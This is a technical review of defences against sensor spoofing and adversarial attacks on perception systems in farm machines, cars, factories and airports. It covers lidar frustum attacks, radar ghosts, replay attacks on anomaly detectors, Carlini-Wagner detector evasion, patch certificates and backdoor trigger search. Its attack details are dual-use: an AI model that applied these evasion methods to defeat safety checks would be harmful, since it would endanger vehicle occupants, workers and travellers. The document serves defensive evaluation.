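Farmers and factory managers will seldom recognise an integrity attack from its results, so protection depends largely on whether a machine can detect false data as they arrive. The machine can check a signal against something the attacker couldn't predict, the geometry of the scene, recent readings or another sensor. These checks work well against attackers who don't try to evade them, but researchers have beaten all four with attacks designed to pass.

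### Signals that an attacker can't predict

A sensor that emits its own signal can vary it at random and check that the echo varies with it. The best-known example is PyCRA, built by Shoukry and colleagues, which switches the signal off at random times. They tested it on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on readers for radio identification tags. In their simulation of a car braking on ice, an attacker made one rear wheel appear to turn more slowly than it did, and the car skidded off the road despite its anti-lock brakes.

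PyCRA relies on the attacker's circuit being slow to stop when the sensor stops emitting. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Sampling Race* that the sensor measures the incoming signal only at intervals, so an attacker who reacts before the next measurement goes undetected. They built PyCRA's check into a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with cheap parts. They concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of such sensors existed at the time. According to the paper, PyCRA's only secret is the timing of the changes in the sensor's signal. A sensor that measured more often, or varied other features of its signal as well as the timing, should be harder to spoof undetected.

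Radar signals have more properties that can be varied, including phase and starting frequency. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), researchers made false obstacles appear on the radar of a self-driving test car, then tried two defences. The radar sends 128 short frequency sweeps in a burst and combines their echoes. The first defence starts each sweep at a random phase, or point in the wave's cycle, and the receiver corrects for that phase when it processes the echo. Genuine echoes then line up, so 128 echoes of equal strength add up to 128 times the strength of one. False signals lack the random phases, so they don't line up and typically add up to only about √128, or 11, times the strength of one. In the experiment, the false object turned from a sharp peak into a smear. The second defence, which varies the starting frequency at random, also left the attack with no meaningful effect.

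The attacker in this test sent sweeps with a fixed phase. An attacker that returned each sweep as it arrived would also return its random phase, and a reflector does this automatically. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes reflecting panels that create ghost targets or suppress real echoes without transmitting anything. Random sweeps therefore defend against transmitters that generate their own sweeps, but probably not against reflectors.

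The other defence in *Who is in Control?* looks for statistical traces of an added signal. It measures how spread out, lopsided and peaked the received values are, and a model trained on 3,000 attack-free signals flags signals that don't fit. The model was tested only on 3,000 signals recorded under attack, so the test can give a detection rate but not a false alarm rate. Farmers might switch the check off if it raised too many false alarms. Dust, rain or a neighbour's radar might also change the statistics that the defence measures.

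### Lidar pulses that pass through solid objects

A solid car blocks lidar pulses, so few echoes should come from behind it. In 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* introduced two defences based on this kind of reasoning. CARLO rejects a detected object if too many pulses seem to have passed through it. SVF gives each point a confidence score based on how the scene looks from the lidar's position, and the detection model uses the scores along with the points.

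Both defences greatly reduced the success of simple attacks that put a false car just ahead of the vehicle. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, reproduced this result but found that CARLO stops working at longer distances. Lidar pulses spread as they travel, so the number that reach an object of a given size falls with the square of the distance. A car at 30 metres receives one twenty-fifth of the pulses it would receive at 6 metres, so CARLO has few to count. At 30 metres, simple attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence.

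CARLO also created a new weakness, because false points can make pulses appear to have passed through a real car, which CARLO then rejects. In the researchers' simulations, this attack could succeed over 40% of the time at 50 metres. Designers should be wary of any check that can delete an object, since hitting a real object usually does more harm than braking for an imaginary one.

### When the camera and the lidar agree on something false

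Many self-driving systems use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. If an attacker adds lidar points to an empty stretch of road, the camera shows nothing there, so the software can discard the points. Hallyburton and colleagues tested this protection on four fusion models. Simple spoofing generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of them. The fourth, EPNet, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

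They then designed an attack to evade the comparison. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so a car in its picture could be anywhere in a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region with its tip cut off that widens away from the camera. False lidar points inside the frustum agree with the picture, because there is a car in that direction. The software may then report a second car, or report the real one several metres from its true position.

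The frustum attack succeeded against all eight systems tested, including Baidu's driving software. In more than 75 million simulated attempts on recorded street scenes, nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away could be used to create a false object. This figure somewhat overstates a real attacker's chances, because it counts a car as vulnerable if any one of many combinations of false points worked, and a real attacker couldn't try them all on the same scene. But the attack requires no knowledge of the detection model. With a real lidar, the researchers could move false points closer or farther along the line of sight while the attacking device and the lidar stayed still. They did not demonstrate the attack on a moving vehicle.

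The lidar checks also performed badly across nearly 25,000 attempts for each defence. Shadow-Catcher, the third defence in the table, looks for anomalies in the empty region behind an object.

| Defence | Detection model | False objects that passed | Real objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Seven models | 92.3% to 100% | not reported |
| SVF | PointPillars | 90.3% | not reported |
| Shadow-Catcher | Frustum PointNet | 57.8% | 96.9% |
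| Shadow-Catcher | Frustum ConvNet | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Shadow-Catcher | AVOD | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| Shadow-Catcher | EPNet | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| Shadow-Catcher | PointPillars | 91.0% | 68.0% |

With each of these five models, Shadow-Catcher rejected a larger share of real objects than of false ones, so reversing its classifications would have improved it. Its developers had reported better results. Hallyburton and colleagues say the developers tuned it on the test data and gave it the objects' true positions, which no working vehicle has. However, Hallyburton's team had to rebuild the method without its source code, so an error of their own could explain part of the difference in results.

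LIFE, a newer defence, compares camera and lidar data directly. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that it would miss the frustum attack because it makes its main comparisons in the flat front view, where the false points match the camera image. LIFE's developers list false points behind or very near real objects as a common cause of failure.

The missing measurement is distance, and a pair of cameras can supply it. A point Z metres away appears shifted between the two pictures by

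s = fB/Z

where B is the spacing between the cameras in metres and f is the focal length measured in pixels. Take f = 1,000 and B = 0.3. At 10 metres the shift is 30 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 0.3 metres. At 30 metres the shift is only 10 pixels, and the same error changes the distance by about 3 metres. Such a pair would expose a false shift of several metres near the vehicle, but much less reliably farther away.

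The team argues for these stereo cameras in *WARNING* (Pratt School of Engineering, 2022), an article from their university. Hallyburton calls them a more reliable check, but adds that nobody has sufficiently validated software that decides whether stereo and lidar data agree, or what a car should do if they don't. Covering all sides of the vehicle would also require several pairs of cameras. The team also suggests that nearby vehicles share data, since a laser attack is unlikely to reach many of them at once. Two tractors in the same field could do this, though many farmers run only one.

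### Motion that no real object could make

A false object has to behave like a real one for as long as the attack lasts. Tracking software predicts where each object will be at the next measurement and calculates

g = zᵀQ⁻¹z

where z lists the differences between prediction and measurement, and Q describes how large those differences normally are. This is the residual test applied from one moment to the next. Hallyburton and colleagues set the threshold for g so that 99% of genuine measurements should pass. At five measurements a second, the tracker would wrongly reject one about every 20 seconds, which does little harm because the next one usually passes.

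Most of the false measurements also passed. In an intersection scene, the attacker moved the false points a little at a time, and the tracker accepted eight of ten detections in two seconds. It then predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five false measurements made a car travelling at the same speed appear to pull away, which could lead cruise control to speed up towards it.

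A false radar target's distance also has to change at the speed the radar measures for it. A crude spoofer fails this test, but Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, built a system that controls distance and speed together. It made a car radar detect a phantom emergency stop and a phantom acceleration, with matching distance and speed measurements in both cases.

The vehicle's own movement is harder to falsify from outside. VisionGuard, developed by Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), checks whether the vision system's results conflict with that movement. They tested it in simulation and in physical tests against nine published attacks on cameras or camera-lidar fusion, and report that it was effective. The principle should suit a sprayer, because the speed at which plants pass through the picture can be compared with the speed measured at the wheels. A replayed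 recording of another field would probably fail this check. A printed pattern lying among the plants would move at the right speed, but the vision system might label it differently from one picture to the next.

*A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* recommends checking radar targets across time, viewpoints, frequencies and types of sensor. The viewpoints need to be far apart. Kortz and colleagues made their panel imitate the reflections of three objects for seven neighbouring antennas at once. The errors were about 1% to 3% of the signal's energy, smaller than the nearly 8% difference between the two most similar objects. More widely spaced antennas would be harder to deceive, as would a sensor that hops to frequencies the panel can't control.

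### Satellite position, wheels and crop rows

GPS is easy to imitate because receivers can't authenticate its signals, according to *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*. Checking one sensor against others therefore matters more for measuring position than for detecting obstacles. Shoukry and colleagues describe the simplest version, which compares how fast the GPS position changes with the speed measured at the wheels. A mismatch means one of the sensors is faulty or under attack.

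This test catches jumps but misses slow drift. With only its wheel and motion sensors, the simulated paddy tractor drifted by about 12 centimetres a second. A spoofer who moved the reported position by one row of corn (50 to 76 centimetres) over a minute would shift it by only about 1 centimetre a second, far too little for sensors of that quality to detect. Better motion sensors would help, but their errors also add up over time.

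Crop rows don't have this problem, because the camera measures the machine's sideways distance from them in every picture. If the steering follows a false position, the tractor starts to cross the rows and the camera shows it. But the camera can't use the rows to measure how far along them the machine is. The rows also look alike, so the picture may look exactly right even if the machine entered the field one row off. To detect that error, it would need to count rows from the field's edge or recognise a surveyed post. There are also no rows to compare during planting, when the false positions of May 2024 entered the records of where crops were planted.

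Two sensors may also be less independent than they appear. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* describes driving software that uses the car's position to choose which part of the camera image to search for traffic lights. A false position can then spoil the camera's result even if nobody has tampered with the camera. A sprayer that used its map to decide where to look for rows could have the same fault. Its software should find the rows from the camera image alone before comparing them with the map.

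### Plants that watch many sensors at once

Factories and water plants have dozens of sensors for pressure, flow and temperature, and a process anomaly detector learns how their readings normally relate to each other. Many detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs normal readings with little error, so a large error raises an alarm.

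*Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) tested such a detector on two datasets from water distribution systems, with 43 and 82 variables. The data included physical attacks on the plants. Erba altered the sensor readings to conceal those attacks and measured the share of attacked readings that still raised an alarm. The detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal readings in both plants.

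| How the attacker conceals the attack | 43 variables | 82 variables |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replays old readings from every sensor | 0% | 7% |
| Searches for changes with knowledge of the detector | 14% | 7% |
| Uses a network trained only on normal readings | 14% | 31% |

Replay was the simplest method and the most effective overall, but it worked badly when the attacker controlled only some sensors. Replaying old readings on 25 of the 43 sensors raised the detection rate to 94%, well above the rate with no concealment, because the old readings did not match the current ones from the other sensors. The attacker who knew the detector needed to control far fewer sensors, and altering the right three of the 82 reduced detection to 14%.

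These percentages make the detector look slightly worse than it is. The smaller plant takes a reading every 15 minutes, so an attack lasting 50 hours covers 200 readings. If 14% of them raise an alarm, the operator gets about 28 alarms, compared with an expected two in normal operation. An operator who counted alarms could still notice the attack, though not during a full replay. The larger plant takes a reading every second, so a false alarm rate of 1% means more than 800 flagged readings a day. Operators would have to group these into incidents before a count would be useful.

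The greenhouses and vertical farms that Vakhnovskyi described could face the same problem, since their controllers also depend on related sensor readings. Erba's results suggest that growers should keep at least a few sensors on a separate network, because an attacker who can replay only the other sensors' readings may set off the alarm.

### A tractor with a camera, radar and GNSS

Suppose a tractor is spraying young corn at 15 miles an hour, or 6.7 metres a second. Besides its camera, radar and GNSS receiver, it has wheel and motion sensors. Its software could combine the checks in this order:

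1. Test each signal by itself. The radar randomises its sweeps and marks targets that smear. The software marks any satellite position that the tractor couldn't have reached since the last one, and any series of pictures in which the plants move at the wrong speed.
2. Compare measurements over time. The distance to a radar target should change at the speed the radar reports. The satellite track should match the wheels over a second, and over a minute with more room for error.
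3. Compare sensors. Each radar target should have something of a believable size in the same direction in the picture. The rows in the picture should lie where the map and satellite position put them.
4. Decide how long to wait. If a check runs five times a second and wrongly fails 1% of the time, three failures in a row should occur by chance about once in 56 hours. The wait costs up to 0.6 seconds, or 4 metres of travel.

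The 56-hour figure holds only if errors are independent, and on a farm they aren't. A cloud of dust spoils many pictures in a row, so in practice the alarms would come more often. Four metres is also too far for the tractor to travel towards a possible person, so it should begin to slow at the first sign of one.

What should happen next depends on which sensors disagree and which mistake would be worse.

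| Disagreement | Possible innocent cause | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| The radar reports an obstacle and the picture shows none | Dust, glare or a small metal object | Slow down at once, and stop if the target remains |
| The picture shows a person and the radar reports nothing | A weak echo or a wrong label | Slow down at once, and stop if the person remains |
| The satellite position departs from the wheels or rows | Wheel slip, blocked satellites or a solar storm | Stop spraying, stop saving the map and hand over the steering |
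| The camera finds weeds where the crop row should be | Bare patches, late weeds or a dirty lens | Leave the plants unsprayed and save the pictures |

A majority vote would be a poor substitute for these rules because discarding the reading that fits worst can remove the only correct one, as in the theory section's example of three range sensors. Averaging is no better, since a position halfway between a true row and a false one is still wrong. The software should keep the readings separate and show the driver which two disagree.

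Stopping can also cause problems. Anyone who can trigger a stop can delay the work, and a tractor shouldn't halt halfway across a public road. If it has no driver, it might have to move slowly to a safe place using sensors that aren't part of the disagreement. The tractor also shouldn't resume work just because the sensors briefly agree, since the attacker may only have paused. If there is a driver, they could first check the tractor's position against a surveyed post. Saving the raw readings from the minutes before the alarm would let an investigator examine them later.

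None of the studies tested this sequence on a farm machine, and Hallyburton's remark about stereo cameras applies to it too. Developers have put much more work into finding disagreements than into deciding what to do about them. A manufacturer could first run the checks for a season without acting on the results and count how often they would have stopped the machine.

### One camera over a conveyor

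An inspection station with a single camera can use few of these checks. The camera emits nothing, and Shoukry and colleagues argue that such passive sensors can't meaningfully resist a false physical signal. Each picture shows a different part, so one picture hardly helps to predict the next. The station also has no second sensor to compare with the camera. It can confirm that pictures arrive on time and that a fixed mark beside the conveyor looks as it should, but neither check covers the surface of the part.

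With a second camera, the system could use the stereo formula. If the cameras are 10 centimetres apart and half a metre above the part, and f is again 1,000 pixels, the surface shifts by 200 pixels between the two pictures. A feature 5 millimetres higher shifts by 2 pixels more. An intruder who replaced one camera's file would have to match these shifts, and one who replaced both files would have to make them consistent with each other. Two cameras that send their pictures through the same computer give less protection than two with separate connections.

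The second camera helps less if someone has altered the part itself, because a mark printed on the surface shifts between views exactly as the surface does. The second camera may still weaken a calculated pattern by viewing it from another angle, since the X-ray objects and leaf patches both lost part of their effect when turned. However, an attacker who knew about both cameras could design a pattern for both.

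Lamps in different positions separate print from shape more directly. For a matte surface, the brightness at a point is roughly

I = ρ(n · l)

where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, n is the direction the surface faces, l is the direction of the lamp, and the dot stands for the cosine of the angle between them. Take one picture with each of two equally strong lamps and divide the first by the second. The reflectance ρ cancels, and with it any printed pattern:

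I₁/I₂ = (n · l₁)/(n · l₂)

With the lamps at 45 degrees on either side, a flat surface gives a ratio of 1 whether it is white, grey or covered in print. Where the edge of a dent tilts the surface 10 degrees towards the first lamp, the ratio rises to about 1.43. A pattern designed to hide the dent in an ordinary picture would not change the ratio, so the dent would still show.

The formula fails on polished metal, which reflects the lamps like a mirror, and a hairline crack may be too narrow to produce a clear ratio. The station must also take two exposures before the part moves. For matte plastic or coated parts, a second lamp could be a cheap addition that would also reveal ordinary shallow dents.

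## Detection by examining images, training data and the data's origin

An inspection station with only one camera can't check its images against a second sensor, but its software can still examine each image for signs of an attack. Researchers have built many such detectors for adversarial examples, and most work well until an attacker designs the attack to evade them.

### Signs of an altered image

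One kind of detector compares the model's answers for an image before and after filtering. Suppose a model puts the chance that a part is defective at 10% from the original image and at 85% after slight smoothing. Smoothing rarely changes the score of an ordinary image that much, so the detector flags the image.

Other detectors examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from an image. Ordinary images of the same class tend to produce similar activations, so the detector flags an image whose activations lie far from the usual ones. In some designs, a second network learns to tell the activations of clean images from those of attacked images.

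A large difference between an image and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it also suggests something unusual, as it does with the readings from water plants. AdvRAD makes a similar comparison to find scratches.

### How ten detectors failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Their attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

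‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term measures how far x′ is from the original x. The second term falls as the model's output shifts towards the attacker's chosen label, and c sets the relative weight of the two terms.

One of the ten detectors examined a network's inner layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. The attack was not yet designed to evade the detector.

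They then attacked the classifier and the detector together, treating "attacked" as one more class that the combined system could choose. If Z is the classifier's highest score and D the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm, the new class gets the score

(D + 1) · Z

With Z = 10 and D = 0.2, the new class has the highest score, 12, so the system flags the image. If D is −0.2, the new class scores only 8, another class scores higher, and the image isn't flagged. The attacker runs the ordinary attack on this combined system, aiming for a wrong label other than "attacked". Any image that succeeds has fooled both networks. This worked completely against the inner-layer detector. The attacker had to change the images about a third more than without the detector, but people still couldn't see the difference.

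The blur filter was even easier to beat. Averaging neighbouring pixels before classification stopped 80% of the weaker attacks, but the blur is only another calculation at the start of the network. An attacker who includes it when computing the gradient doesn't need to change the image any more than they would without the blur.

The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network, ran the image 30 times and raised an alarm if the answers varied. The first attack aimed at it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a poorly chosen formula in their own attack. After they rewrote the formula to fool many random versions of the network at once, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A vendor's report that a detector survived an adaptive attack may therefore show only that the attack was badly designed.

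Another detector worked on the handwritten digits in MNIST because the images' borders are almost always black, and attacks left faint traces there. This effect disappeared on colour photographs. A detector could seem effective for the same reason at an enclosed inspection station with a plain background, but an attacker could evade it simply by leaving the background unchanged.

Keeping the detector secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker the classifier and, in place of the real inner-layer detector, a copy trained on different data. Altered images that fooled the copy also fooled the real detector 84% of the time, and 98% with somewhat larger changes.

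### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now attack their own detectors more often. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) both include attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* counts an attack as successful only if it causes a wrong label and evades the detector. Buyers need the success rate measured this way.

Detectors are better than in 2017 but still far from safe. At a 5% false alarm rate, attackers got past the detector in *Learning to Verify* (2026) much less often than past older ones, though the tests used small-image datasets such as CIFAR-10. For patches, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) concludes that adaptive attacks can "substantially bypass existing defenses". Defences that used complex models or random steps held up relatively well, partly because attackers struggled to calculate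 useful gradients through them. A better attack could remove that advantage, as happened with the random network of 2017.

*SpaNN* (2025) gives a reason to distrust developers' own tests. Its attack was designed to evade the SpaNN patch detector, but it also reduced the performance of two older detectors, Jedi and Themis, to well below what their developers had reported for attackers who knew the defence. SpaNN detected more of these attacks than the older detectors did.

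Reconstruction-based detection has also proved vulnerable in a related field. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies detectors that recognise AI-generated images by how well an autoencoder rebuilds them. Small, calculated changes to the images made the detectors much less accurate, even when the attacker used a different autoencoder from the defender's. Detecting an attack on a factory image is a different task, but it relies on the same kind of error score.

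Another approach is to detect the attacker's preparations, since a black-box attacker may have to send the model many nearly identical images. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) looks for such a series. An adaptive attack called OARS still got through, but only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper argues makes the attack pointless. This is true if a person will look at the image, but on many production lines nobody looks at the parts that pass. The method could suit an online crop-diagnosis service, but it can't detect an attacker who practises on their own machine.

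### What a patch certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given clean image, no patch up to a stated size can change the result. The proof holds for any patch pattern or position, and whatever the attacker knows.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, explain the best-known method, PatchCleanser, which works with any image classifier:

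1. The software prepares square masks, spaced so that any patch of the stated size fits completely under at least one. For a patch p pixels wide and masks s pixels apart, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide. With p = 5 and s = 5, the masks are 9 pixels wide, and 36 of them cover a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.
2. The model classifies 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, the software returns that label.
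3. If they disagree, the software takes each copy in the minority and adds every other mask in turn. If a copy's label never changes, the software returns it. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

A clean image can be certified only if the model labels it correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides it completely. The result is identical to the clean image under that mask, so the model labels it correctly, and adding any second mask doesn't change the label. A copy in which the patch still shows may get a wrong label, but a second mask that covers the patch restores the correct one, so the software rejects the wrong label.

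With an ordinary ResNet-50 network, this method certified only 4.8% of traffic signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A single mask could hide the number on a speed-limit sign. Saxena and colleagues trained the network on masked signs, which raised the certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean signs was 93.7% with the defence and 99.2% for the ordinary network without it. They tested 2,000 signs and added the patches digitally.

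Small defects may be harder to certify than signs. If a mask hides the number on a sign, the network can sometimes use the rest of the sign, but if a mask covers the only crack in a casting, the image shows a sound casting and training cannot recover the crack. A mask can hide a small blade in a bag in the same way.

### The best certified figures

Most developers report results on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares defences against a single square patch covering about 2% of the picture. The last two defences raise an alarm instead of restoring the correct label, so for them the middle column shows the accuracy of the model alone.

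| Defence | Guaranteed result | Accuracy on clean images | Certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | Correct label | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | Correct label | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Correct label | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | Correct label | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| One-mask check | Alarm | 82.5% | 69.3% |
| HiCert | Alarm | 82.5% | 82.0% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest share of images with a guaranteed correct label. The method uses one round of masks, arranged so that at least six cover any patch. It lowers accuracy on clean images from 84.8% to 84.5%. One round may still take a lot of computation, because the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for these settings.

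Their proofs concern the placement of the masks, but the vote that follows has a gap. According to the paper, if a label appears exactly six times, the software returns it, and otherwise it returns the majority label. If a patch leaves seven masked copies with the right label and gives all the others the same wrong one, the vote returns the wrong label. The 75.5% figure is therefore less reliable than PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which Lyu and colleagues also measured.

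An engineer can issue PatchCleanser's certificate for a clean test image, but a working system receives images that may not be clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify an image whose label a patch has already changed. The 62.1% is therefore a forecast about a set of images, and the software can't apply it to a particular bag.

MRCert can certify such images by using up to four masks at once. In a test with real attacks, it certified 24.8% of the images that had fooled the model, while PatchCURE certified none. Certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That may be fast enough for a slow inspection station, but it is too slow for a moving sprayer.

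*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the same team's HiCert. For nearly every image that the model classifies correctly, HiCert guarantees an alarm if a patch changes the label. It raises the alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, or the same label with low confidence. It also flags 48.6% of correctly classified clean images, compared with 16.0% for the older one-mask check. A less cautious setting certified 77.9% of images with 25.6% false alarms, which would mean 256 needless searches for every thousand harmless bags.

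All these certificates cover a single patch, so a certificate for one 2% square wouldn't apply to the four small patches in the cassava experiments, even though together they also covered about 2% of the image. The figures are also for models that give each image one label, while baggage detectors have to find and label several objects. None of these certificates replaces the training defences tried against the calculated objects in the *X-Adv* experiments.

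### Searching the training images

A backdoor enters a model before it is used, so a defender can look for triggers in the training images. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of doing this for military object detectors. The method assumes that a pasted trigger is harder to reconstruct than the rest of a photograph.

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder trained on MS COCO, a large public set of everyday scenes. It reconstructs each 320 by 320 pixel image and calculates the average error within a 25 by 25 pixel window at every position. It compares the window with the highest error to the errors from a small set of clean images. For a new collection of military and civilian vehicles, 99 clean images were enough, few enough for a person to check by hand.

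The researchers put a colourful 25-pixel trigger at a random place in each test image and mixed the results with the clean originals.

| Method | AUC, everyday scenes (MS COCO) | AUC, vehicles | AUC, everyday objects (VOC2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD, a patch finder | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, from factory inspection | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

Three other factory-inspection methods, including PatchCore, scored about 0.5 on the everyday scenes, which were less alike than the images these methods are designed for. They might do better on a factory's own training images, which look much alike, but the study didn't test this.

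AutoDetect's main weakness is poor detection of triggers much smaller than its window. With a 25-pixel window, its AUC was 0.527 for a 15-pixel trigger and 0.503 for a 10-pixel one, both close to guessing. A 15-pixel window raised the AUC for the 15-pixel trigger to 0.831, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger's size should run several window sizes. A picture of a banana with a white border was harder to find than the other triggers, probably because it has less contrast. An attacker who knew about AutoDetect could choose a low-contrast trigger, but the researchers didn't test this.

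Half the test images were poisoned, which makes the results look more useful than they would be in practice. AutoDetect classified 95% of the VOC2007 images correctly. If a company had 100,000 images, 1,000 of them poisoned, and AutoDetect caught 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would flag 950 poisoned images and 4,950 clean ones. Someone would then have to check all 5,900.

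An ordinary acceptance test would reveal this attack. When the researchers poisoned 40% of the vehicle images, the trigger worked up to 52% of the time, but the model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 94 to 72 on clean images. Much of this drop seems to have come from the wrong labels rather than the trigger, since the model also put many clean images in the attacker's chosen class. Subtler poisoning needs fewer images and might leave no visible patch to find.

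### What to check when a vendor supplies the model

A buyer often receives a finished model and never sees the training images. Liezenga and colleagues distinguish checks on the data from checks on the model, and the contract determines which are possible. To check the data, the buyer needs the images and labels, or a right to have an independent laboratory scan them. To check the model, the laboratory needs full access to it, including its weights.

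Scanning the images would miss a backdoor like BadSAD's if the contractor withheld the triggered images, and it couldn't reveal that the contractor had changed the training objective. The buyer should therefore also ask who trained the model, which public data and ready-made networks they started from, and who can update the model.

A factory can run some checks without the vendor's help. It can photograph a few hundred of its own parts, have its staff label them, and count the model's mistakes for each type of defect. Crude poisoning should make the model misclassify many parts as the same class. The factory can also paste small patterns onto the photographs and check whether any of them makes the model pass defective parts. Finding such a pattern would be alarming, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger, because the number of possible triggers is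 enormous.

The buyer should also check that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one number in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If the installed model's fingerprint doesn't match the tested model's, the model has changed. The buyer should then repeat the tests, since even a legitimate update can introduce poisoned data.

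### Signing each frame at the camera

A similar fingerprint can protect pictures on their way from the camera. The best place to make it is inside the camera, before a picture reaches any cable or network:

1. **Key.** A protected chip in the camera creates a private key that never leaves it, and a matching public key. During installation, an engineer records the public key in the inspection computer.
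2. **Hash.** For each frame, the camera calculates a fingerprint of the image.
3. **Timestamp and counter.** The camera attaches the time, its own identity and a number that goes up by one with each frame.
4. **Signature.** The chip uses the private key to sign the fingerprint and the attached details together. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
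5. **Verification.** The computer recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. It then checks that the time is recent and that the counter has gone up by exactly one.

Suppose an image shows a cracked casting, and an intruder on the network replaces it with an image of a sound one. The new image's fingerprint does not match the signature, so the computer holds the part for a person to inspect.

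The intruder next replays frame 12,005 from the day before, which shows a sound casting. Its signature is valid, but its timestamp is a day old and the computer was expecting frame 48,211. Changing the timestamp or frame number would invalidate the signature. If the intruder instead deletes frame 48,211, the next frame to arrive is 48,212, which reveals the gap.

A digital signature from the camera's chip shows where a picture came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It can't reveal tampering that happened earlier. If someone disguises a crack in a casting before it reaches the camera, the camera signs an accurate picture of the disguised casting, and the picture passes every check. The same happens if a laser or electrical interference disturbs the image before the chip signs it.

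Implementation details can defeat this protection. If software compresses or crops the picture after signing, the fingerprint changes, so the camera should sign the version it sends. The counter must keep its value through a power cut, and the camera and computer need clocks that an intruder can't reset. In a CT scanner, the sensor unit could sign the raw measurements and the reconstruction computer could sign the finished image. The computer that checks the signatures must also be trustworthy. On the Secure 1000's console, tampered software could have skipped the check and shown the officer a stored image.

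### SINTRA's plans for airport video and radar

SINTRA is a research project on AI for ports, airports and other infrastructure. Its *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (30 August 2026) explains how the project intends to protect airport systems that detect falls, abandoned luggage, fire and smoke in camera images, and track people anonymously by radar. The report gives no measured results for any attack or defence, such as detection rates, false alarm rates or accuracy under attack. Its statements that the systems resist attacks are therefore design aims.

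The most concrete measure for video is to check several frames before raising an alarm. The fall detector checks body angle and speed over a short period. The luggage detector tracks a bag and its owner until they have been apart for long enough. The fire detector raises an alarm only if a minimum number of recent frames show signs of fire. These rules should stop an attacker from causing a false alarm with one altered frame.

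Rules that require a detection in several frames could also make a real event easier to hide. If the fire detector needed eight frames out of ten, an attacker would have to spoil only three of every ten to prevent the alarm. SINTRA doesn't give its frame counts or discuss this risk. A pattern that stays in view would also affect every frame, so waiting for more frames wouldn't expose it.

SINTRA plans to use radar as a fallback when fog, smoke or spray blocks the cameras' view. Software would group the radar points by position, movement and strength, and filter out weak reflections and ghost targets. The report attributes the ghost targets to large metal structures and includes no test with a deliberately spoofed target.

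Two other proposals concern where data come from. A permanent log would record each step from the sensor to the model's result, which would help investigators. For a harbour system, the project also describes a reputation score for each sensor, which falls if a camera freezes or a detector replays old signals, until the system ignores that sensor. An attacker who could lower a reliable sensor's score might get the system to ignore it. The report doesn't describe signing frames at the camera, so the log would record as genuine any false frame that entered before logging began.

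SINTRA lists statistical tests, measures of the model's uncertainty and separate detector networks as ways to detect adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner defeated detectors of all three kinds in 2017. SINTRA cites their work and recommends testing its own models with adaptive attacks. The results would be the first real evidence of how well the airport systems resist them.

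## Testing a working system with known samples and judging its alarms

An operator who can't tell whether a particular image is false can still check whether the system gives correct results. In a seeded test, staff put an item with a known correct answer through the working system and check the result. They don't need to know how an attack would work, so the test also finds worn parts, bad updates and dirty lenses. But it measures performance only on items like those in the test.

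### Test bags, reference parts and marked plots

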